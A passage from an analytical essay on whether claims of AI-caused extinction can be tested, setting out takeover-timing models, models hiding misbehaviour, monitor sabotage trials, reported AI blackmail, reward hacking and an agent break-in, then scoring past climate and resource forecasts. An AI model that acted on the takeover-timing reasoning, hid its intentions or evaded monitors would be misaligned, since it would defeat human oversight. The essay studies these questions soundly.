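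These are good reasons to distrust any single test, but tests can still be useful. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith accepts that nobody can safely test how a system behaves when it could actually go rogue. He still thinks researchers could learn a great deal from serious experiments on AI behaviour, especially if AI systems do much of the work, and from tools that reveal what happens inside a model.

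### When an AI system would act

Even if an AI system becomes powerful gradually, its behaviour can change abruptly. Suppose its chance of taking over successfully rises from zero by one percentage point a day, and the system can estimate that chance accurately. If it will try only when the chance reaches 90 per cent, people would see it behave well through day 89 and attempt a takeover on day 90.

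How many tries people get depends partly on how long the system waits before attempting a takeover. If it acts when its chance of success is 5 per cent, people will probably stop it and learn from what happened. They would have an 86 per cent chance of surviving three such attempts, by this system or others. If the system waits until its chance of success is 95 per cent, people have only a 5 per cent chance of surviving the first attempt.

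An AI system with goals of its own has reason to delay a takeover attempt only if waiting makes those goals more likely to be achieved. Suppose it would eventually have a 95 per cent chance of success, but there is a 90 per cent chance that developers will first replace it with a model that doesn't share its goals. Waiting then gives its goals a 9.5 per cent chance. If only a successful takeover matters to it, it should try as soon as its chance is higher than that, and an attempt at that point would fail about nine times in ten. If it were certain that its successors would share its goals, it would do better to leave the attempt to them.

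Barak doubts that a model would care only about taking over the world, identify with future models, and hide its aim and wait for them. A model with other goals could often advance them by smaller misdeeds, such as misusing a company it already ran. He also expects competing companies to release many models, so some would get caught even if each judged its chances correctly.

The opposite view is that models may learn to hide their intentions before they become able to take over. Suppose that, on some scale of ability, models can hide reliably at 60 and take over at 100. People would see failures until models reached 60 and very few after that, even though nothing had been fixed. If models could hide reliably only at 120, Barak would be right, and the warnings would continue until models reached 100. Nobody knows which will come first, and the order may differ between models.

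This makes a fall in visible failures hard to interpret, because better alignment and better hiding would both produce it. Barak has a co-author, on a paper about AI systems that scheme against their developers, who disagrees with him about what to expect if alignment fails. The co-author expects observed misbehaviour to fall towards zero and look like progress, since companies have an incentive to train models against the misbehaviour they can see without fixing its cause.

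### Whether the lessons carry over

Yudkowsky has described how he expects good preparation to fail. Suppose 24 things change between Before and After. Researchers notice early signs of 12 of them and recreate another 6 in the laboratory, but do not foresee the last 6. Two thirds of their safety methods survive those 6 changes, but the other third fail, and he concludes that everyone dies.

Whether that follows depends on how many of the methods have to work and whether they fail independently. Suppose there are six, and each independently has a two-thirds chance of working. If all six have to work, the chance of success is about 9 per cent. If one is enough, as when any of six monitors can shut a system down, it is about 99.9 per cent. But if all six share a weakness, so that they work or fail together, the chance is 67 per cent, the same as for a single method.

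An article on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog proposes using about six "bumpers", any one of which is meant to be enough to catch misalignment so that developers can correct it and try again. Its author expects that no model at the relevant level of ability could subvert them all at once, but admits that this is not guaranteed. The article also warns that if developers use the same tests many times, they start to select for models that pass whether or not they are aligned, which would make the bumpers likely to fail together.

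Yudkowsky and Soares use physics as an example of knowledge that doesn't carry over. Newton's theory of motion made excellent predictions for centuries, but it fails at speeds close to that of light. Before Einstein, a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was one of the few hints that something was wrong. If aliens had threatened to destroy the Earth unless people completed an interstellar delivery, scientists could have pointed to extensive evidence for Newton's theory and still failed to make the delivery.

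The example shows that a method that works under familiar conditions can fail under new ones, but not how often this happens. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody tested it there. Shlegeris argues that saying "we can test only when AI systems can't take over" proves little until someone explains why being able to take over would make the methods fail.

His own answer is that the danger is greatest if the AI system is already working against its testers, because it then has a reason to pass every test until it can win. If it isn't working against them, there is much less reason to expect its behaviour to change when it gains the power to take over. This narrows the fourth premise to whether models are deceiving researchers, which researchers can investigate Before. Yudkowsky would reply that many other things change too, such as AI systems becoming smarter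 than all of humanity and designing their own successors.

Good behaviour by today's models cannot settle whether superintelligence allows only one try. In an essay titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, says he considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". Both judgements can be true because current models are much easier to oversee than a superintelligence would be. Bad behaviour is more informative, because if a method already fails on a model that people can easily monitor, there is little reason to trust it on one they can't.

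### Why survival proves little

Yudkowsky, Barak and Barnett all think that no AI system has yet had the power to kill everyone. Under each of their theories, the probability of surviving until now was about one. Our survival, which some people find reassuring, therefore doesn't favor any of these theories over another, since the likelihood ratio between any two is about 1 to 1. It is evidence only against predictions that everyone would die at a level of AI that developers have already passed.

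Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung except the top one brings five times as much money as the last. If anyone reaches the top rung, the ladder explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. Barak replies that experience with AI so far does not suggest a ladder like this. But someone safe on the tenth rung has had the same experience whether the ladder explodes at the eleventh or not at all. That experience is therefore not evidence for an explosive rung either, so Yudkowsky and Soares need other grounds for believing in one.

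Once AI systems have the power to kill everyone, a record of past survival also won't show that they were safe, because only survivors can look back. Imagine 1,000 worlds that each release ten dangerous systems, where every release has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone in that world. About 349 of the worlds survive all ten. Their historians record ten releases and no extinction, as they would if the systems had been harmless.

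An outsider who picked one world in advance and saw it survive could treat its survival as evidence that its systems were harmless, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 3 to 1. Philosophers disagree about whether the inhabitants can reason the same way, since they could never have observed their own extinction. Even if they can, ten releases without a disaster would be too little evidence to justify confidence that the eleventh was safe.

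None of this applies to failures that people survive and can observe, such as a failed takeover attempt, a model that deceives its developers, or a safety method that stops working on a more capable model. If AI systems usually tried to take over when they had a 10 per cent chance of success, there would be about nine failed attempts to study for every successful one. Someone who expects no failed attempts has to explain why, for example by arguing that AI systems will be patient and good at hiding their intentions. Before AI is capable of taking over, people can test that explanation by checking whether models become better at recognising tests and behave worse when they think nobody is watching.

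The charge by some critics that the whole theory is unfalsifiable is fair only if its defenders refuse to make predictions of this kind. Visible failures alone, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, cannot show whether Barak or the book is right, because Harms also expects warning signs and thinks developers are already seeing them. A more useful prediction would be about a safety method that works on successive generations of models. On Barak's view, if the method is going to fail, it should get visibly worse as models improve. Yudkowsky and Soares would be less surprised than Barak if it still passed every ordinary test but a closer look inside the newest model showed that it had stopped working.

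## Deriving predictions that could prove a claim wrong

People can usefully test the claim that superintelligence will kill everyone only before the final outcome. To do so, they need an intermediate prediction, which is one derived from the same theory about what they will see before that outcome. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares offer none.

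### The charge

Barnett and colleagues say the book's theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes testable predictions only about future superintelligence. They agree that asking for evidence from an actual superintelligence would be unreasonable, but the theory is about what training does to AI systems, and companies are training AI systems now.

Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement lists six kinds of misbehaviour by current AI systems, including blackmail by one Claude model, regular cheating on coding tasks by another, and excessive flattery by a version of ChatGPT. They write that the list fits their theory of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are thoroughly human, so the list fits a theory of "human drives" better.

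In a line-by-line reply to the essay, a writer who signs as S.K. points to stranger behaviour. GPT-4o wrote obsessively about spirals, and xAI's chatbot Grok responded to a badly written instruction by calling itself "MechaHitler", which almost no human would do. This is the right kind of evidence, because the two theories make different predictions about behaviour that people seldom show. But S.K. chose the examples after seeing them, and anyone looking for oddities among millions of chatbot conversations will find some.

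Two of the essay's accusations are hard to reconcile. Barnett and colleagues say that the theory makes no clear predictions in advance, but also that it would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely, if ever, catch them doing. The rarity of such plots is evidence against the theory only if the theory predicts them at this stage, and in that case it is falsifiable.

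The most charitable reading is that the theory did predict something and its defenders reinterpreted it afterwards. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models, or how easily companies would get them to behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that their theory had always been compatible with both. This charge is about the two men's conduct, and readers can check it by comparing what they wrote before and after these developments.

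Barnett had drawn a similar distinction in the discussion under *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a statement from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute. After he complained that the institute's researchers rarely made new predictions about the years before disaster, Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether the same complaint applied to him. Barnett said he would not call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had often made detailed predictions about the next several years. Kokotajlo considers his views similar to the institute's but less extreme, so theories of this kind can yield testable predictions if someone works them out.

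### Knowing the end but not the way there

According to Barnett, Yudkowsky answers the charge by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. Barnett calls this a cop-out, since forecasts usually become less accurate the further ahead they go.

Other people in the discussion offered cases where the outcome is easier to predict than how or when it comes about. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. Nobody can predict the moves of Stockfish, a chess program, but it will beat any human player.

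Both examples help Yudkowsky less than they seem to. The theory that makes us so sure the atom will eventually decay also gives the probability that it survives to any given time. The atom has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the first minute and about 1 chance in 1,000 of surviving ten. If it survives ten minutes, the half-life estimate is probably wrong. People are confident that Stockfish will win because they have seen chess programs win so many games, but nobody has yet seen a superintelligence compete with humanity. Barnett adds that the comparison assumes a two-sided contest that the AI system would want to win.

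Another commenter proposed the sensible rule that someone who can predict an outcome can usually also predict something earlier that is specific to their theory, even if they can't predict everything that will happen first. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth may not know its colour, but can say where telescopes will see it next. People who predicted that Covid-19 would infect millions within five months also had a figure for the second month.

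An intermediate prediction can test a forecast long before its final date. Suppose 100 people have a new disease and a forecaster expects the number to double every 10 days. That means 6,400 cases on day 60 and about 3.3 million on day 150. If there are still only about 100 cases on day 60, we have strong evidence against the forecast of millions three months before its date.

The stronger a claim is, the more we should expect its proponents to predict. Leonardo da Vinci correctly concluded from watching birds that people could fly too, although he could not have described an aeroplane. He was claiming only that flight was possible. Barnett accepts that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but he objects to the much stronger claim that, without a global pause, the chance of doom this century is more than 80 per cent. Being that confident requires knowing a lot about how AI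 will develop, and some of that knowledge should lead to predictions about the next few years.

A claim can be falsifiable without predicting a date. In the parable *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, a critic suspects that a company is a Ponzi scheme, which pays its old investors with money from new ones. The critic admits that the company might survive another two years, and its spokesperson declares the theory unfalsifiable. But the critic could predict that an auditor would find payments to investors with no profits to cover them. The equivalent for AI would be to predict what researchers will find when they look inside a model that behaves well.

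### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

After talking to Barnett in person, Kokotajlo posted a different reply, arguing that falsifiability is "a symmetric two-place relation". If two theories make the same predictions until a certain date, no observation before that date can favour either one. It is therefore a mistake to call one unfalsifiable and conclude that the other is true. Someone can still prefer one theory, for example because it seemed more plausible to begin with, but should admit that it can't yet be tested against the other.

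If Barnett and colleagues and the book both predict that today's models will be helpful most of the time and misbehave occasionally, then the optimists' view is as untested as the pessimists'. Evidence can also favour a theory over one rival but not another. Events have favoured a warning made twenty years ago that AI would soon be very capable over the view that such AI was centuries away, but not over the view of Barnett and colleagues, who also expect AI to become very powerful.

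The symmetry isn't perfect, because in Popper's strict sense the claim that no AI system will ever kill everyone is falsifiable, but the claim that one eventually will is not. Most of this difference disappears once people assign probabilities to particular years, because each year without such a catastrophe is slight evidence against the second claim.

A disadvantage of vague theories is that they gain support only when more precise theories are wrong. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One theory assigns 90 per cent probability to one outcome and divides the rest equally among the others, while a vaguer theory assigns 10 per cent to each of the ten. If the favoured outcome happens, the evidence supports the precise theory by 9 to 1, and any other outcome supports the vague theory by the same ratio. The vague theory's supporters have made no risky prediction of their own, and they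 cannot use the theory to decide which outcome to prepare for.

A commenter in the same discussion suggested asking people who say their theory makes no predictions about the present whether anything in recent years has made them more confident in it. If so, the opposite event should have made them less confident, which means the theory was testable. Someone else objected that people can also become more confident through reasoning alone, as mathematicians do. That is true, but then they should be able to show the reasoning.

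### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1840s, astronomers knew Uranus was not following the path Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and dropped the assumption that astronomers already knew of every planet. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, later called Vulcan. Nobody found it, because this time the error was in Newton's theory.

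The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a theory alone, because deriving a prediction also requires side assumptions, such as how many planets there are and how well the telescope works. When the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further and argued that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

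Arguments about AI rely on side assumptions too. S.K. explains the lack of murderous plots by saying that no current model could survive without people, so destroying humanity would gain it nothing, and that models may not bother to try until they know they can escape. Both explanations are reasonable, but a reader who meets them only after the plots have failed to appear can't tell whether they are right, as the assumption of an unseen planet was for Neptune, or wrong, as it was for Vulcan.

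Le Verrier's assumption about Neptune deserved credit because it led to a new prediction that anyone could check, the planet's position in the sky. S.K.'s assumptions could also lead to a testable prediction. They suggest that models will behave differently once they can survive on their own and know that they can. A defender of the theory could therefore choose a test of that ability now and predict how models that pass it will behave.

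Side assumptions also make a prediction weaker than it sounds. Suppose a theory implies that a model will sabotage its monitor in an experiment, but only if the model is able to, believes that nobody is watching and has something to gain. If each of these conditions independently has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 51 per cent. That is also the probability of sabotage under the theory, even though its supporters may say that it "predicts" sabotage.

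Suppose a rival theory gives sabotage a 10 per cent probability, and someone initially thinks the two theories equally likely. If no sabotage occurs, that person's confidence in the first theory should fall from 50 to 35 per cent. If the researchers had confirmed all three assumptions beforehand, the same result would have refuted the theory. It therefore helps to write the assumptions down first and check as many as possible. Otherwise, whoever made the failed prediction can blame whichever assumption they prefer.

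Consciousness researchers have run into the same difficulty. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* comes from an adversarial collaboration, a project in which supporters of rival theories agree on experiments. When an experiment doesn't directly test a theory, the theory's supporters may need extra assumptions to derive a prediction, so they have little confidence in that prediction. Requiring every theory to make a prediction can also push researchers towards experiments on side issues.

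Attempts to bet on AI risk seem to have run into a similar problem. Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, quotes and disputes a complaint that such bets rarely succeed. According to the complaint, Paul Christiano's attempts to bet with Yudkowsky produced little more than a wager on how soon AI would solve a mathematics olympiad challenge. That wager has a clear answer, but either man could lose it without changing his mind about whether AI will kill everyone.

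### A test worked through

A fair test of two theories can follow six steps:

1. Name the rival theory. "Not doom" is too vague, because it covers many theories that make different predictions.
2. Find an observation on which the two differ, as close as possible to the point in dispute.
3. Write down the side assumptions that each side needs.
4. Have each side state the probability it gives to the observation.
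5. Fix the date, the wording and the person who will judge.
6. When the date arrives, update by the likelihood ratio, whatever the result.

Suppose two sides disagree about whether training a model not to misbehave removes the misbehaviour or only hides it. A developer has trained one model to stop cheating on coding tasks, and the two sides ask whether its next model will still cheat on kinds of task not used in that training. An evaluator they both trust will report by the end of 2027, using a definition of cheating agreed in advance. The side that thinks training only hides the problem puts the probability of "yes" at 90 per cent, and the other side puts it at 30 per cent.

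A reader who gives the first theory a 20 per cent chance can update that estimate by imagining 1,000 worlds. The first theory is true in 200 of them, and the model cheats in 180 of those. The second theory is true in the other 800, and the model cheats in 240 of those. The first theory's chance therefore rises to 43 per cent if the model cheats (180 of 420 worlds) and falls to 3 per cent if it doesn't (20 of 580).

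If both sides had put the probability of "yes" at 50 per cent, the model would have cheated in 100 of the 200 worlds and 400 of the 800. The test would have been useless, because the reader's belief would have stayed at 20 per cent whatever the result.

The result is lopsided because a theory that gives an event a 90 per cent chance gains moderate credibility if the event happens and loses nearly all its credibility if it doesn't. The reader's average belief over all 1,000 worlds is 20 per cent both before and after the test. Anyone who expects a test to raise their confidence on average should already be more confident.

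### Twenty-two people look for a test

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk between 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 2024). The concerned participants were experts in relevant fields. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and the other two were experts. The researchers chose the groups because they disagreed so strongly, so the participants' forecasts don't show what experts in general think.

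Participants considered how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population stayed below one million, for at least a million years. Because no one today could verify that a collapse lasted that long, they looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds.

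They worked on this for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over that time, the concerned group's median forecast fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The discussion caused little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said it was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the forecasts stayed so far apart.

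One of the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would sway them. If AI improved for years without such a finding, the concerned group would be reassured. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

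To raise their estimate from 0.12 to 20 per cent, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. In the coding test, the ratio was only 3 to 1. But five independent observations of that strength, all favouring catastrophe, would raise the sceptic's estimate to about 23 per cent. People who disagree this much should therefore look for a series of tests, since no single test is likely to settle the matter.

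The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Questions about near-term economic effects, a common topic in public debate, were not a strong test for either group.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. If little has happened by 2030, that would not surprise someone who expects the decisive change in 2450, and it might not surprise someone who expects it in 2045.

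This suggests that the two sides disagree about facts more than about values. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, similarly traces most of the dispute to different forecasts and different ideas of cause and effect. Tests can in principle settle disagreements about facts, but people may be slow to accept the results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scientists who had taken part in such projects, only about 34 per cent said that anyone's beliefs had shifted, while 24 per cent said that nobody's had and most of the rest said it was complicated.

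Most of the institute's questions do not resolve until 2030, so it is too early to say which group forecast better. Rosenberg and colleagues also leave open how much weight to give the answers. A group that turns out to be right about AI in 2030 may have good judgement about the next few years but not about 2100.

### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked.

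This seems to support the pessimists. Before it happened, Duncan Sabien, who endorses the book, had written that the institute's predictions about current AI systems "are being borne out", mentioning emergent drives, deception, hacking and brittle proxies. That description fits agents that attack another organisation to find out how to score well.

But these incidents also fit what Barnett and colleagues had written. In their essay, they describe reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored, as one of the most plausible future risks. They also expected a period in which AI systems could resist control in some circumstances but not others. Barak had also expected visible failures that would grow. If both sides would have given such an incident about the same probability, it should hardly change anyone's mind about which side is right.

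Perhaps the two sides would have given the break-in different probabilities. Barnett and colleagues stressed how rare bad behaviour was, and a break-in at another organisation is more serious than cheating on a coding task. But they gave no figures for how often failures would happen or how serious they would be, and Sabien's list names only kinds of failure. Without numbers from before July, nobody can work out a likelihood ratio, and each side can describe the incident as what it expected. The break-in also doesn't settle the forecasters' question about METR, because an AI that can break into a website may not be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown.

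*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptical response to a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, first predicts that "Nothing particularly scary happens" by the end of 2027, beyond the kind of hype-driven scariness already present in 2025. It helpfully sets a date, but "particularly scary" is open to interpretation. In July 2026, an AI system broke into an outside organisation's computers without permission. That may have proved the prediction wrong, but people can disagree about whether the break-in was scary enough to count. A prediction that no AI system would do this would clearly have been wrong.

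### The same demand on the optimists

Barnett and colleagues' own theory is that developers can keep AI safe by correcting each version's failures in the next, as engineers did with cars and planes. They cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, during which models became far better at following instructions because OpenAI kept finding and fixing problems.

The theory is compatible with any series of failures that people survive. If a model misbehaves and the company fixes it, iteration has worked. If the problem comes back, the next version may fix it for good. Even the break-in at Hugging Face could count as a useful lesson. The theory therefore has the same weakness that its authors find in the book, unless they say how many failures, or which kind, would count against it.

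A good record so far is only weak support for a claim. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) points out that predicting no change tends to work well until a sudden change occurs. Suppose one forecaster gives a worldwide catastrophe a 2 per cent chance every year, and another says it will never happen. After 49 years without a catastrophe, the evidence favours the second forecaster by about 2.7 to 1, although the first may have been right. A catastrophe in the fiftieth year would refute the second.

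Fewer complaints from users would not settle the question either, because Yudkowsky and the optimists both expect some visible problems to go away. S.K. quotes Yudkowsky as saying that companies may well learn to control chatbots that feed users' delusions, using patches that "push the weirdness further from view". A useful test has to cover cases the patches did not target. The table lists some candidates.

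| What researchers could measure as models improve | If iteration removes the cause | If iteration hides the symptom |
|---|---|---|
| How often a corrected problem appears in familiar tests | Falls | Falls |
| How often it appears in unfamiliar situations | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Share of failures that developers catch before outsiders do | Holds steady or rises | Falls |
| Time from finding a failure to a fix that lasts | Holds steady or shortens | Lengthens |

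The first row is the easiest to measure, but it is the only one that can't distinguish between the theories. The other rows depend on further assumptions. For example, fixes might take longer because companies were short of staff, so someone would have to record staffing as well. Both sides would still need to put numbers on their predictions. An optimist might say that iteration was not working if more than a third of corrected problems returned in unfamiliar situations.

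S.K. suggests another indicator from the scenario the sceptic was answering, which is whether researchers can still read an AI's reasoning. In the scenario, a company improves its AI one version at a time and still ends up with a badly misaligned system, because its researchers can't read the previous version's reasoning and miss the warning signs. The story isn't evidence that this will happen. But according to the scenario, misalignment would be much easier to notice if the AI systems that automate research still reasoned in mostly faithful English. Researchers can check this for each new model, and a loss of readable reasoning would be bad news for anyone relying on iteration, since developers can't correct problems they don't see.

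### Testing the steps instead of the end

An October 2026 proposal goes further in this direction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends breaking the question of extinction into smaller ones that researchers can study without a catastrophe:

- If an AI system behaves dangerously in a specified way, how likely are people to detect it in time?
- If they do, how likely are they to stop it?
- If a specified disruption happens anyway, how likely are people to preserve or restore essential services?

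Suppose researchers run 1,000 trials in which an AI system attempts a harmless stand-in for sabotage. Monitors notice 950 attempts in time, and staff stop 90 per cent of those, which is 855. The other 145 succeed. If the organisation then restores its services in 80 per cent of those cases, 29 trials end in lasting damage. A single estimate of 2.9 per cent would not show that staff failed to stop 95 attempts they knew about, nearly twice as many as the monitors missed.

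Researchers can use these figures to test the rival theories by repeating the trials on more capable models. Someone who thinks models will learn to hide their intentions should expect detection rates to fall, while someone who trusts iteration should expect them to hold steady or rise. If monitors caught 95 of 100 attempts by one model and only 80 of 100 by its successor, chance could hardly explain the drop. But the developer might have given the second model harder tasks, which could also lower the rate, so the trials have to stay comparable.

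The proposal acknowledges limits to what such results can show. Current systems may be a poor guide to more capable ones, and an organisation's recovery from a local failure does not show that a civilisation could recover from a global one. Researchers could also mistake a temporary loss for a permanent one, because services that are still down when a study ends may come back later. The proposal's strictest condition is that detection must be "timely", meaning that people can still respond effectively, so an alarm that sounds after an AI system has copied itself elsewhere may have to count as a miss.

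## Scoring dated forecasts after the fact

Some warnings about AI come with dates, and some of those dates have passed. Many forecasts combine a theory about how one thing affects another with a guess about what people will do. One part can be wrong while the other is right, so checking whether the event happened by the date may not be enough to score the forecast.

### Separating the theory from its inputs

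Suppose a climate scientist predicts warming of 0.30 °C a decade. The scientist expects greenhouse forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, to rise by 0.6 watts per square metre each decade, and has a theory that each extra watt per square metre causes 0.5 °C of warming. People then emit less than expected, so forcing rises by only 0.4 watts per square metre a decade and the world warms by 0.20 °C a decade. Warming of 0.6 °C takes 30 years instead of the predicted 20. The date was wrong because the scientist overestimated emissions, but the theory was right, since it gives 0.20 °C a decade for the actual rise in forcing (0.4 × 0.5).

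A rival who thinks that each watt brings only 0.25 °C, and that forcing will rise by 0.8 watts a decade, also predicts 0.20 °C. This forecast matches the measured warming because its two errors cancel out. If forcing later rises by 0.8 watts a decade, the world will warm twice as fast as the rival predicts.

Both are best read as conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what will happen if a stated condition holds. When the condition fails, the simplest option is to leave the forecast unscored. If the forecaster published the theory in enough detail, a scorer can also replace the assumed forcing with the measured forcing and see what the theory would have predicted.

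This correction is fair only if the forecaster wrote down the inputs in advance and the scorer doesn't change the theory. The scorer also has to correct the forecasts that seemed to succeed, since some of them were lucky.

### Seventeen climate projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to 17 projections of global temperature, the oldest from 1970. It first compared projected and observed warming up to 2017, or up to the end of the projection if that came sooner. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations, allowing for uncertainty. It then compared how much warming each projection gave for a given rise in forcing with the observed relationship, and 14 were consistent.

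Five projections that had failed the first test passed the second, and one, J. Murray Mitchell's from 1970, did the reverse. Its temperatures had been among the closest to the real ones, but it made two errors that offset each other, as did several other projections of its time. It left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low, and it ignored the time the oceans take to warm up, which made the warming per unit of forcing too high.

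The best-known case is from 1988, when James Hansen of NASA and colleagues published three scenarios for future warming. The one they considered most plausible overestimated the later warming by about 54 per cent. Its forcing rose 27 per cent faster than the real forcing, particularly because they expected more methane and halocarbons. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 shows that the scenario overestimated warming per unit of forcing by roughly 21 per cent, which was within the margin of error.

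Another of Hansen's scenarios assumed drastic cuts in emissions that never happened. Hausfather and colleagues scored it anyway, and it failed both tests. They attribute its failure on the second test to the method, which works poorly when the assumed forcing is very different from the real one. A strict scorer would have left this scenario out because its condition was not met.

The improvement from 10 to 14 is real but easy to exaggerate. The average projection scored 0.69 on both tests, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The second test also has wider margins of error for many of the projections, because past forcing isn't known exactly, and this can make it easier to pass.

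In a commentary, the economist Ross McKitrick, a critic of climate models, describes a second weakness. McKitrick (2020) accepts that assumptions about emissions come from outside a climate model. But the projection also converts emissions into concentrations of gases and then into forcing. A mistake in that conversion is a scientific error, and the correction removes it along with errors about human behaviour.

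Whether to use the correction depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to trust climate physics should use it. But a town that built sea walls in 1988 for the most plausible scenario relied on the uncorrected forecast, which was wrong.

The record is still impressive, because the forecasts of warming did better than a forecast of no change, which was a serious alternative. In the early 1970s people thought the world had been cooling for decades, so a forecast of steady warming could easily have failed.

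### The years before the collapse

*The Limits to Growth*, which Donella Meadows and colleagues published in 1972, used a computer model of population, food, industry, resources and pollution. In its "standard run", which assumed people would carry on much as before, industrial output and food per person peaked early in the twenty-first century and then collapsed, and the population began to fall some decades later.

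*The Limits to Growth* included a table showing that known reserves of gold would last nine years if consumption kept growing, and 29 years if reserves were five times as large. Critics often describe this as a prediction that the world would run out of gold by 1981, but the nine-year figure applied only if no more gold was found, and mining companies found more. The table only calculated how long a given amount of gold would last, so the collapse in the book's standard run is a much better test of its theory.

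In 2008 Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, compared the model with 30 years of data and found that the data fitted the standard run better than two more hopeful scenarios. In 2021 the analyst Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four scenarios and found that two fitted best. One has twice the resources of the standard run and ends in a collapse caused by pollution. In the other, new technology softens the decline. In both, growth stops within a decade or so of her study.

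These comparisons mostly test the years before the predicted collapse. Population, industry and pollution grew in every scenario until about 2020, and Herrington herself pointed out that the scenarios diverge little before then. Someone who expected growth to continue for centuries would have predicted much the same figures, so the likelihood ratio between "growth and then collapse" and "growth" is close to 1 for most of the period.

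The standard run made one earlier prediction that could fail. Turner's 2014 update has industrial output per person falling from about 2015, but world manufacturing output per person has grown since then. Herrington's better-fitting scenario puts the fall later because it starts with more resources, but nobody can measure the world's total usable resources as scientists measure greenhouse gases. Doubling the assumed resources improves the model's fit without showing that the rest of the original theory was right.

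In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to match recent data, and it again produced a collapse, with some peaks coming later. The good fit does not test the model, because they used the same data to make the adjustment. The next test is whether industrial output per person falls over the coming decade, and whether scarce resources or pollution cause the fall.

### Famines and five metals

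In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Famines killed millions of people that decade, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere, but not hundreds of millions. World food production grew faster than the population.

Correcting the inputs would not make Ehrlich's forecast more accurate, because the population grew in the 1970s about as fast as he expected. He misjudged the response to that growth, underestimating how much more food farmers could grow with fertiliser, irrigation and new varieties of wheat and rice.

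In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich and two colleagues that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich's side chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the total price, after inflation, was higher in 1990, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if the price was lower. The world gained about 800 million people in those ten years, yet all five metals became cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

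Who wins the bet depends heavily on the decade. In 2010 the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski checked the same bet for every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won in more than 60 per cent of them. The real bet began after a decade of high commodity prices. Its outcome was also partly due to events unrelated to scarcity, such as the failure in 1985 of an international agreement that had kept the price of tin high.

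That doesn't show Ehrlich's theory was right either. About a hundred overlapping periods contain only ten or eleven separate decades, so one long boom can decide the bet's outcome in many of them. The price of a metal is a proxy for its scarcity, and over ten years demand, wars and recessions can move it far more than scarcity does. Neither man should have gained or lost much credibility from one such bet. The failed famine forecast is stronger evidence against Ehrlich because it was about the harm itself.

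In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 trends that they expected to worsen, including global temperature and the amount of forest. Simon refused. He wanted to bet on measures of human welfare that he expected to improve, such as life expectancy, and compared their offer to betting on the condition of a running track instead of the runners' times. Many of the 15 trends were control variables, and Simon's theory was that people would thrive even if those got worse.

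### An Arctic without summer ice

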